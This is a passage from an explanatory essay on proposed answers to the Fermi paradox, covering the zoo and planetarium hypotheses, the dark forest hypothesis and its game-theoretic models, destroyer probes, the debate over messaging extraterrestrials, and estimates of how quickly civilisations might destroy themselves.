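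Ball admitted that the zoo hypothesis is "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable by future observations". It predicts that we will never find other civilisations, because they do not want to be found and have the technology to stay hidden. Felton (2023) reports in *The Zoo Hypothesis* that Ball also found the idea psychologically unpleasant, but added that other unpleasant scientific hypotheses had turned out to be correct.

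### What the keepers might want

Ball and later writers proposed several versions of the idea, which differ mainly in the keepers' motive. (Civilisations might also hide because they are afraid of each other, but that is a separate answer.)

| Version | What the keepers want | What they must do | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | To study us, or to keep a wilderness | Stay away and out of sight | They change their minds, or somebody slips up |
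| Laboratory | The result of an experiment on us | Control our surroundings without our noticing | They finish the experiment |
| Interdict | Knowledge from untouched worlds, and safety for both sides | Agree on a ban and enforce it | One message or ship that breaks the ban |
| Nursery | Young species that grow up undisturbed | Leave living planets alone | The species grows up |
| Admission | New members who are fit to join them | Watch for signs of maturity | We meet their standard, whatever it is |
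| Planetarium | To stop us learning that they exist | Fake everything we observe | We spread too far for the fake to keep up |

Ball himself proposed the laboratory variant, which he called "morbid and grotesque". He considered it outside science because experimenters who interfere with us could also interfere with our observations. One of those observations is the silence that the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

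Martyn Fogg proposed the interdict in 1987. According to *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016), it forbids other civilisations to contact us or to let us see them, for their sake as well as ours. The civilisations that kept Fogg's reserves would also get information from them.

In 1983, Brin seems to have preferred the explanation that Crawford calls "Nursery". Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) describes two forms of it. In one, older civilisations leave a planet fallow while its inhabitants mature. In the other, they wait until we are fit to join a galactic club. Brin also considered that they might have shut us in because we are dangerous.

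If other civilisations are waiting for us to mature, we may be able to end the quarantine ourselves. The SETI Institute notes that people who want to send messages to the stars use the zoo hypothesis to justify doing so. In 2016 João Pedro de Magalhães proposed using radio and television to invite anyone who might be listening to respond. He thought a reply was unlikely but that the attempt would be inexpensive. Getting no reply would prove very little, since the other civilisations may be waiting for something other than an invitation.

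The most extravagant version is Baxter's (2001) *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, which suggested that the empty universe we observe is artificial, perhaps a virtual reality. According to Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII*, its purpose is to hide whoever runs it from us. Baxter estimated the energy needed and found that a civilisation with the resources of a whole galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation, but that no conceivable machine could do the same for a human culture about 100 light years across. Settlers who left the Sun in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light would reach that size in 500 years, so Baxter's hypothesis, unlike Ball's, limits how long the concealment could last.

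The planetarium hypothesis also requires only one civilisation to maintain the illusion, since we would never see the real sky or anything other civilisations did in it. But if the sky is fake, so is our evidence for the age and size of the Galaxy, which is what made the silence puzzling in the first place. Ball found the same fault in the laboratory hypothesis.

Drake objected that human history does not support an ethic of non-interference, and that nothing suggests we would follow one if we were settling the stars. Ball's reserves and uncontacted peoples are a partial answer, because they show that a powerful culture can sometimes restrain itself, but this protection is recent and has to be enforced.

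The science fiction writer James Cambias doubts that hiding would be ethical. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) quotes his argument that an honest visitor would introduce himself and leave if asked, while a hidden observer treats people like bacteria and gives them no choice. Some civilisations might reject a rule of staying hidden for this reason, but not all of them necessarily would.

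### Two jobs, one of them billions of years long

The keepers have to prevent anyone from settling the Earth, which accounts for Fact A, and prevent us from noticing that anyone exists, which accounts for the Great Silence.

Crawford's observation that nobody ever took over the Earth covers the billions of years when it had only microbes. A rule against contacting civilisations would not have stopped a settler who arrived two billion years ago, because Earth had no civilisations then. To explain why nobody settled here, the rule must have protected any planet with life, or perhaps any planet that might one day have it. The nursery and a zoo that its keepers value as a wilderness can both include such a rule.

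Amri Wandel of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has suggested that the quarantine could last only a few thousand years, or even a few hundred, if other civilisations care mainly about technological societies. But this shortens only the second task, and by less than it seems to.

Light and radio signals from distant stars take years to reach us. If a civilisation 100 light years away picked up our 1920s broadcasts in the 2020s and switched off its transmitters at once, we would still receive its old signals until the 2120s. If observers near the Earth ordered the whole Galaxy to hide from us, the order would take 50,000 years to reach a civilisation 50,000 light years away, and that civilisation's last signals would take another 50,000 years to reach us. For us to hear nothing from it today, the observers must have sent the order at least 100,000 years ago. Many distant civilisations would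 be too faint for us to notice anyway, but the conspicuous ones would have had to hide long before we had radio.

Hiding is also difficult. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo …*, rate the zoo hypothesis above most of its rivals. But in a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, they list several things that would be hard to conceal, including the waste heat that any large use of energy produces and the many inhabited planets that a crowded Galaxy would contain.

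Debris is a third problem. Crawford explains that a spacefaring civilisation sheds large amounts of it even if it never leaves its own system. Starlight pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space, and giant planets can fling out larger objects, including abandoned spacecraft. Civilisations that turned back every ship might still be unable to stop dust-sized fragments of alloy from drifting into the Solar System. They would also have to clear up after anyone who came before the rule existed or who broke it.

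Cambias thinks the secrecy would fail, because any civilisation able to guard a star system gives off heat, radio waves and laser light that the inhabitants will eventually detect. Guarding from farther away takes a larger and more powerful force, which is no easier to hide. The guards must also tell outsiders where the boundary is. If they do this by shooting at incoming ships, a visitor who controls many star systems may shoot back.

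The keepers could probably hide the boundary more easily than the guards who enforce it. They could send their warnings outwards in narrow beams that never cross the Solar System, but the guards would have to stay hidden for as long as there are astronomers on Earth.

### Poachers and surplus reserves

Hanson accepts that some groups might leave some places unused as nature reserves, but not that they would leave most places unused. He expects each additional reserve to provide less valuable information than the last, and he expects groups that use more of their resources to outcompete groups that leave them idle. Space is also so large that keeping poachers from settling a reserve would take substantial resources.

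Poachers are a problem whatever the keepers' motive, but the falling value of reserves matters more if the keepers want information, as in Fogg's interdict. The thousandth untouched planet may well not be worth the effort of guarding for that purpose. Keepers who protect young species for the species' own sake would value it as much as the first.

Hanson's other objection is that if someone had settled most of the nearby stars and spared only ours as a reserve, we would see the changes they had made. A larger reserve does not solve the problem, because even if it covered the whole Galaxy, we could compare our Galaxy with its neighbours, and they look much the same. Either their inhabitants have also left them untouched, or nobody has restructured any of them.

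This objection assumes that advanced civilisations visibly alter the places they settle. A defender of the zoo hypothesis can deny this, or suppose that the civilisations keeping us isolated hide the alterations. Either reply requires those civilisations to control how everyone builds as well as where everyone goes.

### Could the first civilisation make the rules?

Independent civilisations have no obvious reason to agree to leave us alone, but they might all follow rules set by the first. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, used random simulations to estimate how long the first civilisation might have been alone in the Galaxy, drawing the dates at which civilisations appear from a bell curve. Few civilisations appear at the early end of the curve, so the gap between the first and second can be very long, up to 300 million years in Hair's simplified model.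 The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell had already imagined a "pre-emptive" civilisation of this kind, which sets the rules for all later ones.

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, replied that a lead in time is not enough. An older civilisation can shape a younger one only if its influence arrives before the younger one has formed its own customs, and nothing travels faster than light. Forgan tested this with the quantity

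H = c²T² − d²

where T is the time between the appearance of one civilisation and the next, d is the distance between them, and c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilisation can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it. If H is negative, the younger one develops alone and the "chain of culture" breaks.

Forgan placed between 100 and 10,000 civilisations at random around a ring that includes the Sun's orbit and ran five versions of the model 10,000 times each. In all five, H swung between positive and negative values, and the chain kept breaking. He then ran a more realistic simulation of the Galaxy's stars and planets 30 times with a sparse population and 30 times with a crowded one. The chain broke in every sparse run and hardly formed in the crowded ones.

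These results look too pessimistic, because Forgan makes a mistake when he converts H into years. He measures distance in kiloparsecs (about 3,260 light years each) and time in millions of years, and says that an H of about 2,000 gives the older civilisation roughly 50 million years to send signals before the younger can receive them. Light travels about 307 kiloparsecs in a million years, so the correct figure is √2000 / 307 million years, or about 150,000 years. If the same mistake affects the simulations, light travels about 300 times too slowly in them.

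A rough check supports this suspicion. The ring is at most 59,000 light years across. With 100 civilisations spread over billions of years, the typical gap between them is tens of millions of years, so a signal would nearly always arrive in time. With 10,000, about one link in sixteen would fail. A chain that needs every link would therefore break in a crowded Galaxy but usually survive in a sparse one.

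In 2016 Forgan counted groups of civilisations instead of links between them. He placed civilisations in a ring between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the Galaxy's centre and drew their dates of appearance and lifetimes from bell curves. The earliest civilisation leads the first group. A later one joins if the leader's signals could have reached it before it emerged and their lifetimes overlapped. The earliest of those left over starts a second group, and so on until every civilisation belongs to a group. Forgan ran each combination of settings 30 times.

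When civilisations lasted 100,000 years and appeared within a few million years of each other, populations of more than 1,000 settled into about three groups. When they appeared over hundreds of millions of years, each civilisation formed its own group unless there were more than 300 of them. With 500 civilisations, a single group formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. Overall, though, Forgan concludes that a single "Galactic Club" requires all civilisations to last much longer than a million years and to appear quite close together in time. He thinks such timing is unlikely, and that the Galaxy is more likely to contain several "Galactic Cliques" with different ideas about us.

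Forgan also concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilisation could not unite the Galaxy, but his model does not show this, because it drew every civilisation's lifetime, including the first's, from the same distribution. The ring is 20 kiloparsecs across, or about 65,000 light years. If the first civilisation transmits for longer than 65,000 years before anyone else appears, and never stops, every later civilisation will develop within reach of its signals. Forgan acknowledged this exception in 2011, though he thought such a civilisation improbable.

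Hair's reply therefore holds if the first civilisation lasted. Its lead of 300 million years is more than 4,000 times as long as light needs to cross the ring. Self-replicating probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in 20 million years, half of it spent flying and half building copies. That is a fifteenth of the lead, so the first civilisation could have had a machine at every star before the second existed. But that civilisation, or its machines, would then have had to keep the same policy for billions of years, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of that.

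Forgan's groups consist of civilisations that could have heard from their leader. This is a lenient test of whether they share its views, because a civilisation can receive signals without obeying them. Forgan expects customs to change within a group. He thinks that if the whole Galaxy does follow one rule, somebody probably imposed it by political or military means.

The zoo might cover only part of the Galaxy. Forgan allows that the Earth may lie in the territory of one conservative clique that is determined to avoid contact. Such a clique could turn back ships, which would explain Fact A, but it could not block light and radio waves from everywhere else. Its borders would also not stay fixed for long. Brin pointed out that stars orbit the Galaxy at different rates, so our nearest neighbours keep changing, and the Sun has completed about twenty orbits since it formed.

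### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch rule out every rival to the zoo hypothesis except extreme rarity. They think humanity may be able to determine which of the two is correct within the next half-century.

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch reject the other answers, according to Centauri Dreams. They argue that interstellar travel is possible, since known physics would let us send a payload to another star this century. Short lifetimes would have to apply to every civilisation to explain why none has visited us. Some models of settlement leave parts of the Galaxy unvisited for the whole of the Earth's history, and Crawford and Schulze-Makuch consider these mathematically valid but implausible.

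These particular objections rest on a general one. Civilisations presumably vary in how likely they are to destroy themselves or to settle other stars. The more of them there have been, the more must have survived and expanded, and we ought to see those. If there were only ever a few, we would not expect any such extreme cases.

This argument also works against the zoo hypothesis. Civilisations presumably vary in how willing they are to leave us alone, and a large population should include some who refuse. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch acknowledge that all these civilisations would have to agree on the same rules and might have had to keep them for billions of years. They quote Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker*, whose narrator reports that "different kinds of races were apt to have different policies for the galaxy".

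By 2026 Crawford was giving this point more weight. He calls the expectation of shared rules a case of the "monocultural fallacy", a term from the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues. He concludes that the zoo hypothesis appears incompatible with civilisations being common, even though it was meant to explain how they could be. He is therefore left, reluctantly, with "nothing" as the alternative.

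Crawford's conclusion is a little too quick, because the zoo hypothesis, unlike the other explanations that rely on behaviour, allows for enforcement. If most civilisations prefer contemplation to travel, the few that don't can still travel. In a zoo, one sufficiently powerful civilisation could keep the others away from us, so only that civilisation needs a motive for leaving us alone. The conditions on it are demanding, because it must be very old and able to act throughout the Galaxy, yet leave no trace that we can see and have no use for the planets it guards.

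Ten civilisations might well agree to leave us alone, but ten billion almost certainly would not. Centauri Dreams expresses a liking for the zoo hypothesis as the only way to imagine a Galaxy in which civilisations are common, but still puts the number of technological species at between one and ten. If there are so few, their rarity already largely explains the silence.

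## The view that civilisations hide from each other out of fear

Civilisations might also keep quiet because anyone who attracts attention risks an attack. This is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, quotes the novel's central passage, in which every civilisation is an armed hunter creeping through the trees. A hunter who finds anyone else, even a "delicate infant", can only "open fire and eliminate them".

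Under the dark forest hypothesis, each civilisation hides for its own safety, and others destroy those that do not. The hypothesis therefore does not need the shared rules that the zoo hypothesis requires. This is its main attraction as an answer to Fermi's question, because a civilisation that did not hide would not survive long enough to fill the Galaxy.

### Liu's premises

The novel begins with two axioms: survival is a civilisation's first need, and civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. These axioms give civilisations a motive for conflict, but Ou (2026) points out in *Dark Forest Theory* that two civilisations could satisfy both and still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, enforce a treaty, defend themselves easily or communicate often.

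Liu adds two ideas that make peace harder. One is the "chain of suspicion". Civilisations light years apart cannot check each other's intentions, and a hostile one would also claim to be friendly. Even if both are peaceful, each may attack because it suspects the other is frightened enough to attack first. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) doubt that the two could even understand each other. They argue that words get their meaning from use in a shared context, so learning an unknown language takes more interaction than exchanging signals over such distances allows.

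Liu's other idea is the "technological explosion", a leap in ability that takes less time than an exchange of messages. A civilisation 100 light years away sees us as we were a century ago, and even a strike at almost the speed of light would take another century to arrive. A neighbour that looks weak may therefore be strong by the time a strike reaches it. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, describe an extreme case, a civilisation living on ships so fast that time on board runs 10,000 times slower than outside. During one year on board, a rival elsewhere could go from starting to farm to building spacecraft.

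In *The Dark Forest Rule*, Yu (2015) compared Liu's forest to the "state of nature" described by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which people live without a government to protect them from each other. Yu revised the rule to recommend only concealment, because a hunter who shoots may attract more advanced hunters. The safest course after discovering someone is therefore to neither contact nor attack them.

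### Announce, stay silent or strike

Ou turns the argument into a game between two civilisations. Each first decides whether to announce itself or stay silent. If they locate each other, each then decides whether to strike or wait. Silence is the better choice when

(λ_R − λ_H)(ρ_D − ρ_0)M > B + C

Here λ_R and λ_H are a civilisation's chances of being discovered if it reveals itself and if it hides, and ρ_D and ρ_0 are its risks of extinction with and without discovery. M is the loss from extinction, B is the benefit of open contact, and C is the loss from hiding.

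Suppose a civilisation loses 1,000 units of value if it goes extinct and 1 if it hides. Announcing itself brings an expected gain of 5 from contact but raises its chance of discovery from 10 to 50 percent. Silence is then the better choice if discovery adds more than 1.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If half of all attacks succeed, this happens when more than 3 percent of civilisations attack whoever they find.

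The case for striking is weaker. Let q be the chance that a strike succeeds, K its cost, and r the chance that the other side strikes. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target then fires back with the same chance of success. The expected payoffs are −rqM for waiting and −(1 − q)qM − K for striking, so striking is better when

r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

The table uses the same M of 1,000 and a strike that costs 10 units. Waiting costs nothing if the other side also waits.

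| Chance that a strike succeeds | Payoff from waiting if the other side strikes | Payoff from striking first | Strike if the other side's chance of striking is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −900 | −100 | 11% |
| 50% | −500 | −260 | 52% |
| 20% | −200 | −170 | 85% |
| 10% | −100 | −100 | Never |

Putting a higher value on survival strengthens the case for silence almost without limit, but not the case for striking. If extinction counts as a loss of a million units instead of 1,000, even a tiny extra risk of it justifies hiding. But a civilisation whose strikes succeed half the time should still strike only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to attack.

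The chain of suspicion changes this less than the novel implies. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the other side will attack whatever happens. If each round of worrying about the other side's worries adds to the fear in proportion, the estimate rises to 19 percent, then 27, and eventually approaches certainty. Ou shows that this assumes some peaceful civilisations would attack at the slightest fear. If they all have the same threshold, fear either stays where it started or jumps straight to certainty. When strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, peaceful civilisations have no need to attack if 10 percent of civilisations are committed attackers, but all of them should if 12 percent are.

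Below the threshold, each side's best reply is to do what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual attack can both be stable. The game therefore gives much stronger grounds for expecting silence than for expecting attacks.

Ou's simulations also separate hiding from striking. In one, a tenth of civilisations attacked everyone they found, and 70 percent of strikes succeeded. The share of civilisations that broadcast fell from 70 percent to 5 percent or less in all twelve runs, but striking nearly died out among the rest. Two civilisations rarely found each other at the same time, so most strikes destroyed a civilisation that had not yet noticed the attacker.

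In another simulation, civilisations grew and sometimes advanced suddenly. Even non-hostile civilisations struck 68 percent of those they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1 percent of their equals. This is close to Liu's dark forest, but the result depended on attackers losing almost nothing when they struck. When Ou raised the attacker's loss from 0.05 to 5 percent of the loss from extinction, first strikes almost stopped.

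### Probes that destroy rivals

An older idea, which Brin discussed in 1983, is that someone released "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that seek out and destroy other civilisations. Brin's popular account, *Xenology*, compares them to the Berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction and suggests that a civilisation might have released them by accident.

In the dark forest explanation, living civilisations stay silent out of fear. Destroyer probes would instead leave the sky silent by killing every civilisation that gave off detectable signals, and perhaps many that didn't. The probes' builders need not have feared anyone, and may have died out long ago. A single launch would be enough, since the probes could cross the Galaxy in about twenty million years.

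### Two billion years in plain view

Smith objects that space is not like a dark forest, because little between the stars blocks the view. An advanced civilisation could therefore look for others with large telescopes instead of waiting for them to send signals.

Earth's history is a good test of this view. Its air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and distant astronomers could have inferred from this that the planet probably had life. Probes sent to destroy that life could have crossed the Galaxy a hundred times in that period. Nobody sterilised the Earth, so civilisations that attack every living planet either do not exist or have never been within reach.

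A defender can reply that hunters attack only civilisations with technology, because microbes are no threat and living planets may be too numerous to destroy. But this conflicts with the premise that technology can advance suddenly in the time between messages. A hunter 1,000 light years away would detect our radio transmitters 1,000 years after we built them, and its weapons would take at least another 1,000 years to reach us. If sudden advances are common, the safest policy for a hunter is to strike while a planet has only animals.

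Our survival since we began broadcasting is much weaker evidence. A hunter whose weapons travel at a tenth of the speed of light could hear us and hit us within a century only if it were within about nine light years.

The hunters could avoid the delay by leaving a probe beside every living planet. This is probably the best version of the hypothesis, but it is also the easiest to test against our own history. A probe in the Solar System would have detected our broadcasts within hours, yet no probe has acted in the century since they began. One could still be set to respond to something else, such as our first starship.

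### Witnesses

Every strike also risks revealing the attacker to a civilisation it has not found. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, cites a calculation by Janne Korhonen in which an attacker must identify the target, hit it, destroy it and avoid retaliation from anyone else. An attacker who is 95 percent sure of each step still has a 19 percent chance of being punished.

Dam then considers a civilisation that has identified an aggressor but can never be sure who else is out there. If nobody else acts, it can expect to survive for 2.63 of three rounds if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is certain to be better, whatever else the civilisation believes, only if it puts the chance of outside involvement at 44.5 percent or less. With 200 further rounds instead of two, this limit falls to 3.9 percent.

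These limits are worst cases, in which unseen civilisations punish a strike and help those who hold back. They are higher if the nearest possible witness is too far away to respond soon. Dam shows that facts about the target are never enough to justify a strike, but does not show that striking is a mistake.

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) is more hopeful. It argues that if we found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many others we had not found, and something must be keeping them from attacking. The paper does not say what that is, but fear of witnesses is one possibility. In Ou's first simulation, the habit of striking survived only when hostile civilisations were common, strikes almost always succeeded and no other civilisation could see them.

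These arguments count more against the claim that every civilisation shoots than against the claim that every civilisation hides. Smith asks who would do the killing if everyone is hiding, but silence makes sense even if only a few would shoot. Dam quotes a result from *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) about hunters who would each prefer someone else to fire. As the number of hunters grows, the chance that at least one fires approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what a hunter loses by striking and v is what it gains from the target's removal. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, that chance approaches 90 percent.

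### Why hunters would also settle

Hanson asks why probes sent to destroy other life would not also colonise the systems they visit. Settling would produce more probes and deny resources to rivals, with little downside if the probes could hide where they came from. A defender can answer that a settled system is conspicuous and that hunters want to stay hidden. But Liu's second axiom is that civilisations keep expanding, so a dark forest in which every civilisation stays small contradicts a premise used to derive it. The defender can drop that axiom, which Ou's model never uses, but then competition for resources is no longer a reason to fight.

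Hunters might also thin out other people's probes, which would help to explain why none are here. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilisations build machines for this purpose. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested a related idea, in which copying errors turn some probes into predators that break up others for parts. He placed both kinds around 500 stars and used the standard equations for predators and prey, with some movement between neighbouring stars. Without that movement, the equations at each star are

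dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R RP

dP/dt = b_P PR − d_P P

R and P are the numbers of prey and predators in thousands, the b and d terms set their birth and death rates, and K is now the number of prey the star's resources can support. The populations usually oscillated, and in the simpler runs they settled into a balance. Forgan concluded that predation is "weak at best" as an answer to Fermi's question because so many prey survive.

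With Forgan's settings, the predators remove 95 percent of the prey. The predator population is steady when R equals d_P/b_P, which is 1 with these settings, or 1,000 prey per star. Each star could support 20,000. Half a million prey still remain around the 500 stars, and even one probe per star would make the absence of probes here puzzling.

The number of survivors depends on rates that Forgan had to choose. Predators that multiplied ten times as fast on the same prey would leave only 100 survivors per star. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) adds that we might be living at a low point in the oscillation, which lasts about nine million years in several of Forgan's runs.

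*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* treats Forgan's result as an answer to Sagan and Newman, but it does not cover deliberately designed hunters. Forgan's predators need other probes to reproduce, so their numbers fall when prey is scarce. Machines built to destroy could copy themselves using material from asteroids and continue even after they had destroyed every target. They might well clear the Galaxy of everyone else's probes, but Hanson's question would then apply to them, because the Galaxy would be full of hunters.

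### Whether humanity should send messages

Researchers have argued for decades about whether humanity should send messages to other civilisations, a practice known as METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence). *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) dates the first transmission, aimed at Venus, to 1962. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope sent a short message towards a star cluster thousands of light years away. Supporters such as Douglas Vakoch argue that other civilisations may be waiting for us to make contact first. Opponents fear that a message could bring destroyer probes. They also object that the senders do not have most people's consent and will not be alive to take responsibility if the consequences arrive in a thousand years.

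Supporters also say that it is too late to hide, because our radio and television signals have been leaking into space for decades. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024) notes that these signals may be too weak for anyone to detect. This dispute is about λ_R − λ_H in Ou's inequality. A message adds little risk if others can already detect our technology, but it might add a lot if they can detect only the oxygen in our atmosphere.

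Nobody has a good estimate of how dangerous other civilisations are. *SETI in 2022* (2024) describes Caballero's attempt to estimate how common hostile civilisations are from humanity's history of warfare, and Taylor's rebuttal criticising the method. One species' wars are very weak evidence about the rest of the Galaxy. The astronomer Jacob Haqq-Misra argues, on Planetary Radio's *The policy implications of active SETI* (2023), that we cannot know in advance whether contact would be good or bad. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are more worried, and think that even publishing another civilisation's location would be dangerous, since contacting it would then be fairly easy.

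The dispute is still open. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (November 2026) argues that scepticism about contact now dominates science and politics and blinds us to the help that friendly civilisations could give against dangers of our own making. Few transmissions have been sent, but according to *The Search for Technosignatures*, no policy guides or limits them.

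## The view that civilisations destroy themselves

Civilisations might also be missing because they destroy themselves with their technology before they spread to other stars. The Galaxy could then have produced billions of them and still be quiet today, because the lifetime L in N = BL would be very short.

### L as a guess about self-destruction

In a 1961 paper in *Science*, the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner estimated L, the average lifetime of a technological civilisation, at 6,500 years. He thought the struggle for domination and the desire for an easy life had driven technology forward on Earth, and that the first leads to destruction and the second to degeneration. A civilisation could end with the death of all life on its planet, the death of its intelligent species alone, physical or mental decline, or a loss of interest in science. He also expected a habitable planet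 to produce about four technological species, hundreds of millions of years apart, so the first civilisation we contact would probably not be the first on its planet.

The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii presented these figures in his book *Universe, Life, Mind*. He and Carl Sagan expanded it into *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), in which the number of civilisations again depends mainly on L.

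In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, Sagan (1963) showed how strongly the number of communicating civilisations in the Galaxy, N, depends on their average lifetime, L. His guesses for the other factors implied that one new civilisation arises every ten years, so N was a tenth of L in years. If civilisations destroy themselves soon after they learn to communicate, L is under 100 years and N is under ten. But Sagan thought a civilisation that "learns to live with itself" for the first century would be unlikely to destroy itself later. It might last more than 100 million years, and if all civilisations did so, N would be over ten million.

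Sagan guessed that a few percent of civilisations would avoid destroying themselves, enough to raise the average lifetime to ten million years. If 2 percent last 500 million years and the rest die within a century, for example, the average is ten million. His estimate of a million civilisations in the Galaxy is therefore compatible with most civilisations destroying themselves.

Sagan added that how long civilisations last (L) may itself depend on how many there are (N). Von Hoerner had suggested that civilisations would tell each other early on how to avoid destroying themselves, but in a nearly empty Galaxy there would be nobody to give that advice.

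Published estimates of L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, span five orders of magnitude, and Sagan warned in 1971 that L is an extrapolation "from no examples at all". *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck* (Shostak, 2009) explains why a short L is tempting. Humans developed nuclear weapons at almost the same time as the radio technology that could reveal their presence to others. If this coincidence is general, a species becomes able to destroy itself just as it becomes detectable, and L may be a few centuries or less.

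*The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) gives Drake's own estimate of L, the average time a civilisation remains detectable, as 10,000 years. It contrasts this with the view of David Grinspoon, who expected some civilisations to overcome every threat and become "immortals". Grinspoon set L equal to the fraction of civilisations that do so, multiplied by how long this has been happening. If one in a thousand has become immortal over five billion years, L is five million years.

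In the early 1970s von Hoerner described how even a small risk could make L short. Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, assumed that weapons become obsolete about every seven years and that each replacement risks upsetting the balance of power. If each replacement has a chance q of starting a nuclear war, the chance of a war within τ years is

Q = 1 − (1 − q)^(τ/7)

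If q is 10 percent, war is more likely than not to have broken out after 46 years. Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, gives 95 years for a q of 5 percent and 14 years for 30 percent. There has been no nuclear war in the 54 years since he made the first of these estimates. With a q of 10 percent, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be about 44 percent, so the absence of war is hardly evidence against his estimates.

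He was equally sure that every civilisation would face an overpopulation crisis. A curve that fitted 2,000 years of data reached an infinite population in 2026, and he predicted a drastic change before then, through great effort or great suffering. Growth has since slowed from 2 percent a year to less than 1 percent, largely because people have had smaller families, which suggests that the crisis he thought universal can be avoided.

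### What a technology must do to be the filter

Bostrom argues that a technology can be the Great Filter only if virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover it and its discovery almost always leads to existential disaster. A technology that might well destroy humanity therefore doesn't necessarily answer Fermi's question. By existential disaster, Bostrom means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. He includes a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow, but such a regime would explain only why nobody has come here, since its planet might still be detectable.

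For this explanation to work, almost every civilisation would have to find the technology, and it would have to destroy almost all of those that did. If 99 percent of civilisations find it and it destroys 99 percent of those, about 2 percent survive. Out of ten billion civilisations, that is about 200 million. Several technologies together could leave far fewer. If there were ten dangers and one civilisation in ten survived each, only one in ten billion would survive them all. But this assumes that the dangers are independent, and a civilisation cautious enough to survive the first might well survive the other nine.

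The collapse of a society cannot explain why we see no aliens if its species later recovers. Rome and the Maya cities fell, but Bostrom calls a thousand-year delay "a sneeze" compared with the billions of years by which some planets are older than ours. Even a thousand collapses, each followed by 10,000 years of recovery, would take only ten million years.

Repeated collapse helps a little to explain the Great Silence. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulated civilisations that collapse and recover over 1,000 years, and measured the share of that time in which they are detectable. A civilisation that is detectable for only a fifth of its life contributes a fifth as much to N. But a civilisation needs only one long enough period of prosperity to launch a self-replicating probe, so repeated collapse does not explain Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth.

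Von Hoerner extended this argument to extinction. If one species destroys itself, he argued, its planet can produce another, probably soon in astronomical terms. This "repeated filtering" would eventually fill every habitable planet with civilisations that had overcome all their crises. He therefore did not consider self-destruction the main reason for the silence. He thought the survivors had probably become too stable and sober to want to travel, or had turned to interests other than technology.

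Defenders of the self-destruction view can reply that the disaster might leave the planet uninhabitable, or that a second intelligent species might never evolve. The second reply relies partly on the view that civilisations are rare, because it assumes that intelligence is unlikely to evolve even on a planet that has already produced it once.

### A million people who could each end it

In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), Cooper proposed a technology that might meet both of Bostrom's conditions. Cooper argued that every species that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use the computers that build its rockets to decipher its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. This link between rockets and biology supports the first condition, because a civilisation could hardly develop one without the means to develop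 the other.

The physician John Sotos later modelled this danger with two parameters. E is the number of actors who could each end the civilisation, which depends on its biotechnology. P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, which depends on psychology and society.

One actor fails to end the civilisation in a year with probability 1 − P. If the actors are independent, all E of them fail to do so with probability (1 − P)^E. The chance that the civilisation survives y years is therefore

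S = (1 − P)^(Ey)

When P is very small, this is almost exactly e^(−EPy). Half of civilisations have died when EPy reaches 0.69, so the median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP). The mean is slightly less than 1/(EP).

If a million people have the means to end their civilisation and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in a given year, EP is 0.001. The median lifetime is then about 700 years and the mean about 1,000. The number of survivors halves with each median lifetime, so after 80 halvings, or about 55,000 years, one civilisation in 10²⁴ is left. Hanson counted about 10²¹ stars in the visible universe, so even if every star had produced a civilisation, probably none would last that long.

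Sotos estimated E from records of published biomedical research. Even with optimistic values for P, the model gave human civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries.

In Sotos's model, a technology can be the Great Filter even if it is unlikely to destroy a civilisation in any particular year, because civilisations must escape the danger every year. Bostrom dismissed asteroids and supervolcanoes as filters because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Some would also survive in Sotos's model, but a danger that strikes once in a thousand years on average leaves far fewer survivors than one that strikes once in a hundred million years.

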